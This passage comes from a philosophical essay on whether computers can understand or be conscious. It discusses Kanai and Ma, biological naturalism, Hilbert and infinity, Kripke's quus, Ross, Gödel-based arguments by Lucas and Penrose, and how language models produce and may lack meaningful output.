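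They illustrate the difference with a device that has two parts, *x* and *y*, each of which is always 0 or 1. At every step *x* takes the old value of *y*. Meanwhile *y* becomes 1 if exactly one of the old *x* and the new input is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. An observer outside sees only *x*. If both parts start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, this happens:

| | Start | After 1 | After 0 | After 1 |
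|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *y* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that someone sets *y* back to 0 after the first input. After the next input, *x* will be 0 instead of 1. A table that lists the right value of *x* for every series of inputs would look the same from outside as the undisturbed device, but it has no *y* to reset. Kanai and Ma conclude that the table reproduces the device's behaviour without its organisation. They say the same of a long chain of circuits that uses different parts to calculate each step, because no single part of the chain plays the role of *y* throughout.

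Their main result is that if consciousness depends on organisation of this kind, then any system that intrinsically realises the organisation of a conscious brain is conscious in the same way, whether or not people call it a simulation. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions and don't claim that any existing computer qualifies.

The definitions are useful because they require critics to say what a simulated brain would lack, and supporters to show that a processor moving numbers in and out of memory contains parts that affect one another as neurons do. Defenders of *integrated information theory*, which ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, argue that a conventional computer could match another system's functions perfectly without having the same experience. Kanai and Ma reply that the relevant parts of a computer might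 be combinations of transistors rather than individual ones, but they leave open which parts those are.

### Metabolism or organisation

Searle never specified which of the brain's causal powers produce a mind. Some recent writers have been more definite, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who defended a form of biological naturalism in 2025. Kanai and Ma describe the view as holding that consciousness may require features of living things such as metabolism, cell membranes, neurotransmitters and the way an organism sustains itself. They answer that if one of these is essential, a simulation without it will fail, but that defenders of the view have to explain what the feature contributes, because being biological is not an explanation in itself.

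In 2026 Alexander Lerchner accused computational theories of consciousness of an "abstraction fallacy". Voltages in a chip vary continuously, and he says they count as 0s and 1s only because some "mapmaker" has divided them up that way. He concludes that anyone who thinks the computation itself could be conscious is confusing a map with the territory. Adding cameras and limbs doesn't help, he argues, because a converter turns the camera's signal into numbers before the program handles it.

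The first part of this resembles Searle's claim about the wall and WordStar and has the same weakness, since how the parts of a working computer affect each other doesn't depend on anyone's labels. Like Searle, Lerchner allows that an artificial system with the right physical dynamics could be conscious.

Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner and propose that what computers lack is metabolism. A living cell continually makes and repairs its own parts, whereas engineers build and maintain a robot. An animal's hunger therefore matters to the animal itself, whatever anyone else thinks, while a robot's low battery matters only to its owners.

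They support this with an experiment in which Nasuto and his colleagues grew rat neurons on a grid of electrodes and let them steer a small robot. The neurons received signals from its sensors and sent back commands, but Bishop and Nasuto report no sign of understanding or independent agency. They infer that living tissue isn't enough without the metabolism of a whole organism. But the culture lacked most of a rat brain's organisation as well as the rest of the rat's body, so a functionalist would have predicted the same result.

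They also reply to Kanai. They argue that "the right organisation" picks out a type of system, and that types are abstract, so someone still has to decide which systems belong to the type. In their view, a machine would have to *be* the physical process that constitutes consciousness, as a storm is a certain movement of air and water. But their objection applies equally to their own position. No two animals are physically identical, so "metabolising organism" is also a type, and it covers bacteria as well as whales. If a type can have real members in biology without anyone deciding what belongs to it, it can have them in computing.

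Bishop and Nasuto add that the mathematical biologist Aloisius Louie has proved that gradually adding parts to a mechanism can never turn it into a system that produces all its own components. Even if the proof is sound, it is about what it takes to be alive in a particular sense, so it can't establish that only living things are conscious.

Not every argument of this kind rules out a conscious computer. Campero and colleagues sort 14 objections by how much they would exclude. Some show at most that consciousness depends on more than computation, which leaves open that a digital machine could be conscious partly because of its hardware. Others imply that building a conscious digital machine would be extremely hard, and only some imply that it is impossible. One can also believe that consciousness *is* computation but deny that digital machines can be conscious, because the computation has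 to be analogue, with quantities that vary smoothly.

The philosopher Ron Chrisley makes a similar point with a motor racing example, which Bishop and Nasuto discuss. Driving a McLaren isn't enough to win a Grand Prix, but the car may still be an essential part of one winning combination. In the same way, a program might help to produce a mind that it couldn't produce alone. Bishop and Nasuto answer that the physical processes alone would produce the mind, and that "computation" would only be a label for some of them. But a program determines which physical processes occur in a computer, so changing the program could determine whether there is a mind, even if the hardware matters too.

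### From consciousness to understanding

Most of this recent work is about consciousness, and a computer might lack consciousness but still have some kind of understanding. The arguments apply directly to the experience of comprehending something. They also apply to knowing what symbols refer to if Searle and Horgan are right that only states that are conscious, or could be, have original intentionality.

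On the theories of Dretske, Millikan and Fodor, the connection is much looser. A machine without experience could still refer to hamburgers if its states had the right history or the right causes. Metabolism might still matter in another way, because it offers an account of error. A state that leads a bacterium away from its food is bad for the bacterium whether or not anyone interprets it. If meaning depends on being able to go wrong by one's own standards, the states of a machine with nothing at stake might have no meaning. Dretske would answer that learning can supply the standard instead.

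The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for anyone who ties understanding closely to experience. Predators and mates couldn't tell us from creatures that behaved and talked exactly as we do but had no experience, so natural selection couldn't have favoured creatures that really understood over creatures that only seemed to. Searle could reply that in animals experience helps to produce the behaviour, and that selection favoured it for that reason even if some other mechanism would have worked as well. That reply is reasonable, but Searle would still be allowing that another mechanism might do everything useful that understanding does.

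A simulation of a brain that gave all the brain's answers would perform competently by definition. It would probably also grasp why a rule holds, if that means being able to explain it, notice when it fails and adapt it to a new problem. A simulated mathematician could do everything a human mathematician can with the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, including what SymPy can't. Whether she would also experience seeing why the sum is finite depends on whether the brain's organisation is enough to produce that experience or living cells are needed.

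## Whether a finite machine can grasp the infinite

SymPy has only finitely many rules for its infinity symbol, but that can't be why it fails to grasp the infinite, because people are finite too. Someone who counted one number every second from birth to the age of eighty would only reach about two and a half billion. Nobody has finished an infinite task or seen an infinite collection, yet people seem to understand what it means that the whole numbers never end.

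An idea of something infinite need not itself be infinite. A contributor to AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, points out that the symbol π is a single letter, although the decimal expansion of the number it stands for never ends. Nobody takes in the whole expansion at once. At best we grasp that it never ends, which a finite mind can do.

### Hilbert's strokes

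In June 1925 David Hilbert gave a lecture in Münster on what mathematicians mean by the infinite. Hilbert (1926) argued in *On the infinite* that nobody finds it in nature. Matter comes in atoms, electricity in electrons and energy in quanta, and Einstein had shown that the universe could be finite without having an edge.

Hilbert wanted to base mathematics on something finite, rows of strokes such as 1, 11 and 111. In this system 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 means that two strokes followed by three make the same row as three followed by two. Anyone can check this by looking, as in the letter game, without any idea of infinity.

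A statement about an infinite list can look almost the same as one about a finite list. Let *p* be the largest prime known in 1925, which had 39 digits, and let *p*! be the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *p*. Euclid's method proves that there is a prime from *p* + 1 to *p*! + 1. Here "there is" abbreviates a very long but finite list of possibilities: *p* + 1 is prime, or *p* + 2 is, and so on. If we drop the upper limit and say only that there is a prime greater than *p*, we claim less, but taken by itself the new statement is about an endless list, which nobody could check in full.

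Hilbert proposed treating such formulas as "ideal statements", which mean nothing in themselves but make the rules of logic simpler. Mathematicians had already done something similar with the square root of −1 and with the points at infinity where parallel lines are supposed to meet. Hilbert's one condition was that someone had to prove, by finite reasoning about rows of symbols, that the rules could never lead to the formula 1 ≠ 1. A written proof is a finite object, so whether the rules can lead to that formula is a question about finite patterns, as is whether the letter game can ever produce a false sum.

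If Hilbert was right, mathematicians are like the algebra program SymPy in that they know how to use their infinity symbols, but the symbols don't refer to anything. Hilbert also wanted a reason to trust the rules, which requires understanding why they work, and SymPy has no such understanding. Six years later, Kurt Gödel showed that the proof Hilbert wanted is almost certainly impossible. Hilbert may still be right about how people use the symbols, but they don't have the guarantee he promised.

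### Building the idea from finite experience

In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), the linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez tried to explain how people come to have the idea of infinity, which Hilbert had not attempted. In *How do our brains create Infinity?*, Núñez asks how we can grasp the infinite when our bodies and everything we encounter with them are finite. He answers that we use conceptual metaphors, which he describes as precise mappings that carry inferences from one subject to another.

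In *Where Mathematics Comes From*, Lakoff and Núñez argue that people understand infinity mainly through a metaphor based on processes that finish. Someone who walks to a door repeats a step until they arrive. Adding up 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … also has a beginning and a repeated step, but it has no end. The running totals go 1, 1.25, 1.361 and so on. Lakoff and Núñez think that people imagine the adding has a final result, as the walk does, which in this case is π²/6. They explain points at infinity and infinite sets in the same way.

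This may well be how people first get the idea, but it doesn't explain which final result is correct. The running totals of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … switch between 1 and 0, and imagining that the process has ended doesn't help us choose between them. Mathematicians settle such questions with a definition. A series has a certain sum if, for any margin of error, however small, the running totals eventually come within that margin of that sum and stay there. Every number in this definition is finite. In his lecture, Hilbert honoured Karl Weierstrass for replacing talk of the infinitely large and small with such relations between finite quantities.

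Nothing in the account prevents a machine from having the idea of infinity, since a program can carry inferences from one subject to another. SymPy has no experience of movement, such as walking to a door, from which to draw those inferences, but a robot might.

### The axiom that nobody derived

Eric Holloway wrote in Mind Matters' *Chalmers and Penrose Clash Over “Conscious Computers”* (2022) that people can give a computer rules for handling infinity symbols, but that it could never discover those rules itself, because the axiom of infinity doesn't follow from finite mathematics.

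The axiom of infinity belongs to set theory, which most mathematicians accept as a foundation for the rest of their subject. It states that there is a set that contains the empty set and, for every set *x* it contains, also contains the set made up of *x* and all the members of *x*. Each member leads to a new one, so the set is infinite.

Holloway is right that the axiom of infinity doesn't follow from the other standard axioms. Suppose the only sets are those one can build from the empty set in finitely many steps, collecting finitely many sets at each step. The other axioms are all true of these sets, but the axiom of infinity is false because every set is finite.

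This is a fact about the axioms, however, and it applies to anyone. Mathematicians haven't derived the axiom of infinity from the other axioms either. In 1888 Richard Dedekind tried to prove that something infinite exists by considering his own thoughts. He argued that for any thought *s*, there is another thought, that *s* can be an object of his thinking, and so on without end. His argument relied on this claim about minds and was not a deduction from finite mathematics. When Ernst Zermelo published his axioms for set theory in 1908, he included one stating that an infinite set exists.

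So Holloway would have to show that people can choose axioms in some way that a computer couldn't. Hilbert thought that a new idea needs no justification beyond consistency and success. A program could apply that standard too, at least roughly, though it might choose badly, as people have. It could try out axioms, discard any that led to a contradiction and keep those that gave short proofs of results that had been hard for it to prove.

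Jonathan Bartlett argued in *Why I Doubt That AI Can Match the Human Mind* (Mind Matters, 2019) that computers only generate theorems, while people seem to generate axioms. He asked readers to imagine how a program could prove that every non-empty set of whole numbers from 0 upwards has a smallest member without assuming something just as strong. It's hard to see how it could, but people also assume this principle, or another that implies it.

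Bartlett also overlooks the difference between the rules a program follows and the axioms it reasons from. A program that tests and adopts axioms always follows its programmers' rules, but it may adopt axioms none of them had thought of.

### Plus and quus

Addition applies to infinitely many pairs of numbers, but any person or machine will only ever add finitely many of them. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke used this gap to question whether anybody means anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* notes that he presented the argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke", and thought Wittgenstein might not have approved of his version.

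Kripke defined a function called *quus*:

- *x* quus *y* is *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57.
- Otherwise *x* quus *y* is 5.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. She works out 68 + 57 for the first time and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that she has always used "plus" to mean quus, a function that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The sceptic says she should therefore answer 5 if she wants to keep using "plus" in the same way. Every sum she has done fits both functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that Kripke thought the suggestion crazy but wanted to know which fact about her makes it false.

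She might say that she learned a general rule, such as counting out two heaps, pushing them together and counting the result. But the sceptic can ask what she meant by "counting", since she has only counted heaps of a limited size. More practice won't help, because if she adds numbers up to a million, the sceptic will choose a function that differs from addition above a million.

### Ross's argument

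Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, turned the puzzle into an argument against materialism:

1. Some thinking has one definite form. When people add, they are adding and not doing something incompatible with it, such as applying quus.
2. No physical process has one definite form of this kind.
3. So some thinking is not wholly a physical process.

Ross used "definite form" to mean something fully present in a single act of thought. If I add 11 and 11, I am doing something that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22. He thought an adding machine, which in his words "adds the way puppets walk", never does this, however many correct answers it gives, because its answers will always fit another function that differs from addition only after the machine has stopped working for good. Since no physical fact determines which of the two functions the machine computes, he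 concluded that it computes neither.

A functionalist might answer that addition is a pattern that gears and electronic circuits can share, rather than a particular physical process. Ross replied that this makes the problem worse, because many incompatible patterns fit the same series of physical states.

The obvious objection to Ross's first premise is that people don't really add either, and only come close. Ross thought this gave up far too much. An argument is valid only if every argument of the same form leads from truths to truths, so if nobody ever reasons in a definite form, nobody ever gives a valid argument. Also, to deny that we add, we must have in mind exactly what we are denying. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, adds that science relies on mathematics and logic, so it makes little sense to give up definite reasoning for the sake of a scientific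 view of the mind.

These are good reasons to accept the first premise. But someone who thinks that both people and machines really add can accept it and reject the second premise.

### What a machine would do

The simplest reply to the second premise is that a machine has dispositions as well as a record of past outputs. Chalmers's account of running a program already depends on what a system *would* do. A calculator would show 125 if somebody entered 68 + 57, even if nobody ever does, so it isn't computing quus.

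Kripke answered that dispositions are finite too. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for numbers too big for the person or machine to handle. A pocket calculator isn't disposed to give any particular answer when asked to add two numbers of a trillion digits each.

But we can also look at how the machine works. Suppose it adds as children do at school, column by column from the right. In each column it deals with two digits and a carry that is either 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and an engineer can test them all. A longer sum only repeats the same cases. The machine would need an extra part to compute quus, one that shows 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. It would also need an extra part for a version of quus that departs from addition at a trillion digits. If the engineer finds no such part, addition fits the machine better than quus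 does, even though both fit every answer it has given.

The sceptic can reply that any real machine would run out of memory or wear out before finishing a sum that long, so when we say that it "would" add such numbers, we are imagining a better machine. Kripke also asked what justifies calling a wrong answer a malfunction. If a worn gear makes a machine show 5 for every large sum, it could be a faulty adding machine or a quus machine working correctly. Feser reports Kripke's view that only the designer's intentions could settle which it is, but the sceptic has the same doubts about what the designer meant.

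This is the best objection to the appeal to dispositions, but Ross can't easily use it, given his other claims. He considered the view that a brain can have only finitely many states, enough for perhaps 10¹⁴⁰ different thoughts, which would leave infinitely many theorems of arithmetic that nobody could ever understand. He denied that there are any such theorems if we ignore "accidents" of presentation and intelligence. He also said that the length of a calculation has nothing to do with its form. If we may ignore the limits of a person's memory when we ask whether she is adding, we should be able to ignore the calculator's too.

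### Millikan's hoverfly

Ruth Millikan's theory offers another way to tell a malfunction from correct working. In 1990 she applied it to Kripke's puzzle, using the example of the male hoverfly. When a possible mate flies past, he turns towards her through an angle that depends on how fast her image is moving across his eye. His ancestors did not encounter every possible speed, so their record also fits a strange rule that departs from the ordinary one at some speed they never encountered. Millikan argued that his brain still has the function of following the ordinary rule, because that rule explains how his ancestors caught their mates and the strange rule's extra clause adds nothing to the explanation.

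Feser objects to theories of this kind with an example from Hilary Putnam, which raises the same difficulty as Millikan's frog. Some state in a dog's brain evolved to help the dog get meat, but a vegetable protein that looks, smells and tastes exactly like meat would satisfy and feed the dog just as well. Putnam thought dogs' ideas evolved to be successful or unsuccessful, not true or false.

The difficulty is less damaging to Millikan's answer to Kripke. "Meat" and "anything that tastes like meat" explain the dog's success about equally well, but quus doesn't explain people's success with sums as well as addition does. Its second clause makes no difference until someone reaches 57, and after that it gives useless answers. Scientists rely on explanations of this sort when they say that the heart's function is to pump blood and not to pump it only until the year 3000. That is a reply to the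 objection one can make that a better explanation isn't the same as a fact about what the brain is doing.

### The same doubt about thought

Ross's argument depends on thought being definite in a way that matter isn't. Kripke's sceptic didn't allow this contrast. He granted the woman perfect access to everything in her mind and behaviour, and still found nothing that made "plus" mean plus. A picture in her mind, a special feeling that goes with adding, and a memorised instruction each fit many rules.

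Feser replies that Ross had in mind the grasp of concepts, not pictures and feelings. In the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, to which Ross belonged, sensations and mental images belong to the body, and only the grasp of concepts is immaterial. Meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state that we can't explain in terms of anything else. A written word is an ink mark that might have meant something different, but a concept has no nature apart from what it is about, so the sceptic can't argue that it might have meant something else.

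Kripke considered the idea that meaning addition is a basic state, but called it desperate because it leaves the state completely mysterious. He asked how one finite state in a finite mind could settle the answers to infinitely many sums. Feser answers that a mystery is better than the absurd alternative, which is to deny that anyone ever adds.

That may be enough to answer the sceptic, but it weakens the case against materialism. If we can accept a state that settles infinitely many answers without explaining how it does so, a materialist can say it is a basic fact that certain material creatures have such states. Like Feser, she would give up on explaining meaning in simpler terms, but she wouldn't need to add an immaterial part to the thinker. Ross could insist that no material thing can have such a state. But his reason was that physical processes are always compatible with several functions,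 and the comparison between the two calculators makes that doubtful.

If Ross's argument is sound, no digital computer can add, and neither can a robot, an artificial brain or a human brain working by itself. That would refute the first step of the argument from the brain to thinking machines, along with Searle's view that brains cause minds. But it wouldn't limit how well machines can perform, and Ross agreed that they may produce correct sums more reliably than we do.

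### The incompleteness theorems

The other famous argument comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel published two theorems about such systems in 1931. In modern form they say:

- **First incompleteness theorem.** Let F be a consistent formal system whose axioms an algorithm can list, and which can prove the elementary facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers. Then there is a statement of arithmetic that F can neither prove nor disprove.
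- **Second incompleteness theorem.** Let F also include the usual principle of mathematical induction. Then F can't prove the statement of arithmetic that expresses F's own consistency.

Gödel's own version of the first theorem assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.

The proof begins by giving every formula and every proof in F a code number, which turns questions about proofs into questions about numbers. Gödel then constructed a statement, G, which is true exactly when no number is the code of a proof of G in F. If F proved G, some number would be the code of that proof. F could verify this by arithmetic, and so it would also disprove G. Therefore, if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, which means that G is true.

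F can carry out this reasoning too, so it can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which we have just seen it can't do. So F can't prove its own consistency, which is the second theorem. This is also what went wrong with Hilbert's plan, since the finite reasoning he wanted to use seems to be available inside ordinary systems of arithmetic.

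Gödel's incompleteness theorems apply only to formal systems that meet certain conditions. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger found a complete system for the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition and no multiplication, meaning that it proves every true statement in its language. His system is a counterexample to Mind Matters' 2025 claim that *any* formal system contains true statements it can't prove. Mind Matters also reported Holloway's view that people must exceed every algorithm because they can grasp these truths.

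In his 2022 article, Holloway drew an even stronger conclusion from the second theorem, that no program can be confident that any of its conclusions is true. This doesn't follow, because a system may be perfectly reliable without being able to prove its own consistency. Such a proof would give little reassurance anyway, since in ordinary logic an inconsistent system can prove everything, including its own consistency.

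### From Gödel to the mind

The philosopher John Lucas argued in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961) that the first theorem shows that minds are not machines. Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Its main steps are these:

1. Suppose that some formal system, F, proves exactly the statements of arithmetic that I can come to know.
2. I know that my mathematical reasoning is consistent.
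3. So I know that F is consistent.
4. If F is consistent, its Gödel statement G is true, and F can't prove it.
5. I can follow the proof of this, so I know that G is true.
6. But F proves everything in arithmetic that I can come to know, so F proves G, which is a contradiction.
7. So no formal system captures what I can come to know.

Some formal system can prove whatever an ordinary computer can prove. If the argument works, no computer could match everything a mathematician can know.

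The mathematics is correct, but the move from step 2 to step 3 is doubtful. It requires me to know both that my reasoning is consistent and that F is the system that captures it. If I didn't know the second, I could be sure of my own consistency and look at F's axioms without knowing whether they were consistent.

Turing answered an argument of this kind before Lucas published his. In his 1950 paper, he agreed that any particular machine has limits, but observed that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has none. He also noted that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who catches out one machine hasn't beaten all machines at once, since a cleverer one might answer the question.

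In 1960 Putnam identified the gap more precisely. Given any system F, I can prove only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To prove G itself, I would have to prove that F is consistent, which I probably can't do if F is as complicated as a human mind.

Lucas thought that we are entitled to assume our own consistency. He conceded that people contradict themselves, but said that they correct the mistake when they notice it, and he compared such lapses to a machine's occasional malfunctions. That is a fair description of how people reason, but it supports only the claim that we try to be consistent, and his argument requires that we know we are.

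The history of logic gives little reason for such confidence. As Beeson recounts, Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, tried to derive mathematics from logic using rules that seemed right to him, but Bertrand Russell used them to define a class that led to a contradiction. The logician Martin Davis made a similar point against Penrose in 1990. He argued that an algorithm can write down G for any system, so the only insight a person could contribute is that the system is consistent, and eminent logicians have been wrong about that.

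In 1967, Paul Benacerraf examined the argument without assuming that a person knows which system they are. He concluded that a person might well be a machine, but then couldn't both know which machine they were and prove that it was consistent. If so, Gödel's theorem limits what machines, possibly including us, can know about themselves.

Penrose rejected the suggestion that our rules are too complicated for us to examine. Mathematicians, he wrote, don't accept the authority of obscure rules that nobody could understand, because they can break every proof into simple and obvious steps. Butterfield, in *An undefended flank*, replied that this doesn't follow. The rules that produce someone's thoughts may be hopelessly complicated even if each proof she writes down is clear, because the rules of a proof aren't necessarily the rules of the brain that finds it.

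### A machine with faith in its axioms

In a 1990 commentary printed beside Butterfield's, Chalmers suggested that people "see" that Gödel statements are true because they take it on faith that their mathematical systems are consistent. He thought it wouldn't be hard, in principle, to build the same faith into a machine.

Such a machine could start with axioms F and add the statement that F is consistent, which, by the second theorem, F couldn't prove. It could then add the statement that the resulting stronger system, F₁, is consistent, and so on forever. A single fixed rule would supply endless axioms, none of which followed from the ones before it. This is at least a modest example of what Bartlett said computers can't do.

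Penrose might say that people can always go further than the machine. After F₁, F₂, F₃ and all the rest, we can combine them into one system and start again. We would number the later stages with Georg Cantor's infinite numbers, starting with ω, which comes after every whole number, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Chalmers replied that Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene had shown that no algorithm can name every such stage. He thought this result limits people just as much in practice, because we are finite and would also get stuck somewhere.

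Chalmers also doubted that mathematicians share a single system that the theorem could be applied to. They agree about elementary arithmetic, but some "see" that certain axioms of set theory are true while others "see" that they are false. This objection isn't decisive, since Penrose could limit his argument to arithmetic or to one mathematician.

### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more careful than those who later used his theorem against machines. In a 1951 lecture, he said that at least one of two things must be true: the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve. He hoped for the first but didn't claim to have proved it.

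His conclusion allows that the mind could be a machine. If everything people can ever prove belongs to one consistent formal system, then there are truths of arithmetic they can never prove. That isn't absurd, though it would disappoint someone like Hilbert, who said in his lecture that every mathematical problem has a solution and that we can find it just by thinking.

### Whether I can trust my own reasoning

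Penrose tried again in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), with an argument meant to avoid needing a separate proof that F is consistent. Suppose that I am F. I trust my own reasoning, so I should trust F and anything I can infer from the supposition that I am F. Call the system that contains all these inferences F′. If I trust F′, I can see that its Gödel statement is true. But I worked that out by supposing that I am F, so it is one of the inferences F′ contains. A sound system can't prove its own Gödel statement, so the supposition that I am F must be false.

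Chalmers replied in 1995 that the trouble comes from the assumption that I know my own beliefs to be consistent. It leads to a contradiction even if I am not a computer. Consider the statement "I do not believe this statement", and suppose that I always know what I believe:

1. If I believed the statement, I would know that I believed it, so I would also believe that the statement was false. My beliefs would then be inconsistent.
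2. I know that my beliefs are consistent, so I conclude that I don't believe the statement.
3. But that is exactly what the statement says. I have therefore come to believe it after all.

Logicians can construct a precise version of this statement, much as Gödel constructed G. The reasoning does not assume that the mind is a program, so if Chalmers is right, even a mind that no computer could simulate could not be completely confident in itself, as Penrose's argument requires.

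Penrose answered that he needed to trust only certain beliefs about arithmetic, where this kind of paradox doesn't arise. The restriction would help if he could keep to it, but his argument also requires me to draw conclusions from the supposition that I am F, which is about how my own beliefs arise. It is hard to see how I could move from that supposition to trusting F′ without relying on a general confidence in my own reasoning.

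### A mind that no computer could simulate

Even if Penrose's argument succeeded, it would not exclude a material mind. Penrose (1990) describes minds as features of the activity of brains, and brains as part of the physical world. Like Copeland, he thinks something material need not be computable. He goes further and suggests that the brain might use a non-computable process in the poorly understood region between quantum physics and the physics of large objects.

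Chalmers objected that Penrose had given very little evidence that physics includes anything impossible to compute. Quantum theory is strange, but that doesn't make it impossible to compute. Even if the behaviour of electrons couldn't be computed, the behaviour of neurons still might be.

Penrose's conclusion would therefore contradict the premise that some program can reproduce what matters about the brain, but not the claim that some material thing has a mind. An artefact that used the same physics as the brain might think, although he preferred not to call it a machine. He also held that no computation could properly simulate even the outward signs of consciousness, which makes his view easier to test than Ross's. If computers could do everything that mathematicians can, there would be much less reason to believe Penrose, but Ross could still deny that computers had ever added two numbers.

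## What language models add to the evidence

Penrose's view has become easier to test because *language models*, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, now produce new mathematics. They write by repeatedly predicting how a text will continue. Programmers gave SymPy its rules for infinity, and Schank's team gave its program scripts about restaurants, but nobody wrote the rules by which a language model chooses its words.

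### From text to probabilities

A language model first cuts a text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) gives the example "the cat sat on the mat", which becomes six tokens if each word counts as one. The model then replaces each token with a *vector*, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Words that people use in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

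The vectors pass through many layers of arithmetic. Most current models are *transformers*, in which a step called attention adjusts each word's vector based on the words around it. "Play" therefore gets a different vector in "the children play" than in "theatrical play".

At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat on the", and the vocabulary has only three words, "mat", "sofa" and "moon", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The program raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each result by their total, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text.

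The multipliers in this arithmetic are called *weights*, and they come from training. The training program hides the next word of an existing text and compares the model's probabilities with the word that follows. If the word is "mat", the program changes the weights slightly so that "mat" becomes more probable. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Programmers wrote the arithmetic and the procedure for changing the weights, but they didn't write any rules about cats or mats.

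Older language models counted how often one word followed another. Schüle points out that covering every run of ten words from a vocabulary of 100,000 could take 10⁵⁰ numbers, which is as impractical as Block's table of conversations. A trained network can give sensible probabilities for sentences that were not in its training text, because similar words have similar vectors.

Developers then usually train the model further, often using people's ratings of its answers. Schüle thinks this mostly controls the output and leaves the model's handling of meaning largely unchanged. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) warns against treating the later training as a removable filter, since it changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills. The paper also objects to calling language models "just autocomplete". The phrase describes the original training task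 well enough, but people use a system that has had more training and may be connected to other software. The phrase also doesn't specify what a network has to compute to predict well. Predicting the next word of a nursery rhyme takes only memory, but predicting the last line of an unfamiliar proof is much harder.

### Whether this is still symbol manipulation

Tokens are symbols in the sense relevant to this debate, because the program handles each one according to its number in a list, regardless of what the word stands for. If someone swapped the numbers assigned to "infinity" and "walrus" before training and kept the swap afterwards, the model would learn the same patterns and give the same answers.

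The vectors are less like symbols, because usually no single entry stands for cats, and the same entries help the model handle many words. Newell and Simon imagined a machine that builds expressions out of separate symbols, which doesn't describe such a network well. But every step is still arithmetic, which a person can do without knowing what the numbers represent. Searle could run a language model in his room without understanding the Chinese he handed out. He would need the weights on paper, dice for the random choices and far more time than a human life allows. His critics could give the same replies as before. The fact that the weights are learned doesn't change this part of the dispute.

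Language models weaken the claim that the programmers supply the meaning. A novelist's understanding explains the letters her characters write, but the people who build a language model needn't know any Chinese, so their understanding can't explain its answers in Chinese. The people who wrote its Chinese training text did know the language, but none of them wrote its answer to a new question or a rule for producing one. Any explanation of why the answer is good has to include how training changed the model's weights.

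Language models also supply much of what SymPy's infinity symbol lacked. A current model can explain why ∞ − ∞ is undefined and why 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has a finite sum. Each term 1/*n*² after the first is smaller than 1/(*n* − 1) − 1/*n*. In the sum (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …, everything cancels except the 1 at the start and a remainder that shrinks to zero. The terms after the first therefore add up to less than 1, and the whole series to less than 2. The same model can also discuss endless queues and promises to love someone for ever. If a word's meaning is its role among other words, "infinity" has far more meaning in a language model than `oo` has in SymPy.

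The roles still differ from those in human thought. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeats, with 21 language models, two experiments in which people listed properties of abstract concepts. The models mentioned inner states, such as feelings, less often than people did and produced more abstract properties. Their lists agreed well with one another but poorly with people's, and larger models' lists were no closer to people's. When the researchers asked for ratings instead, the models did reasonably well, and two Google Gemma 3 models had internal features that responded selectively to the relevant categories. The gap probably matters more for "grief" than for "infinity", because definitions of an infinite set don't mention feelings.

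### Whether a model's words refer

A rich role among other words may still not connect "hamburger" with hamburgers, which is the third sense of understanding, knowledge of what the symbols refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that there is no connection:

1. What a speaker's words mean on a particular occasion depends on certain intentions of the speaker.
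2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. So their outputs have no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they assume she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most of us would still judge that she said something false. If so, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though everyone else adopted a more sensible interpretation.

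Pronouns raise the same problem. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" has at least four readings, because either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that if a language model produced these sentences without intending anything, there would be no fact about who was wearing whose glasses.

They extend the argument to all words. A set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and conventions determine which meanings it has in English. But conventions vary. "Boot" can mean part of a car in Britain, while in Canada it means footwear, and the speaker's intention decides which convention applies. Speakers still can't make a word mean whatever they like, because they must have some reason to expect their listeners to understand.

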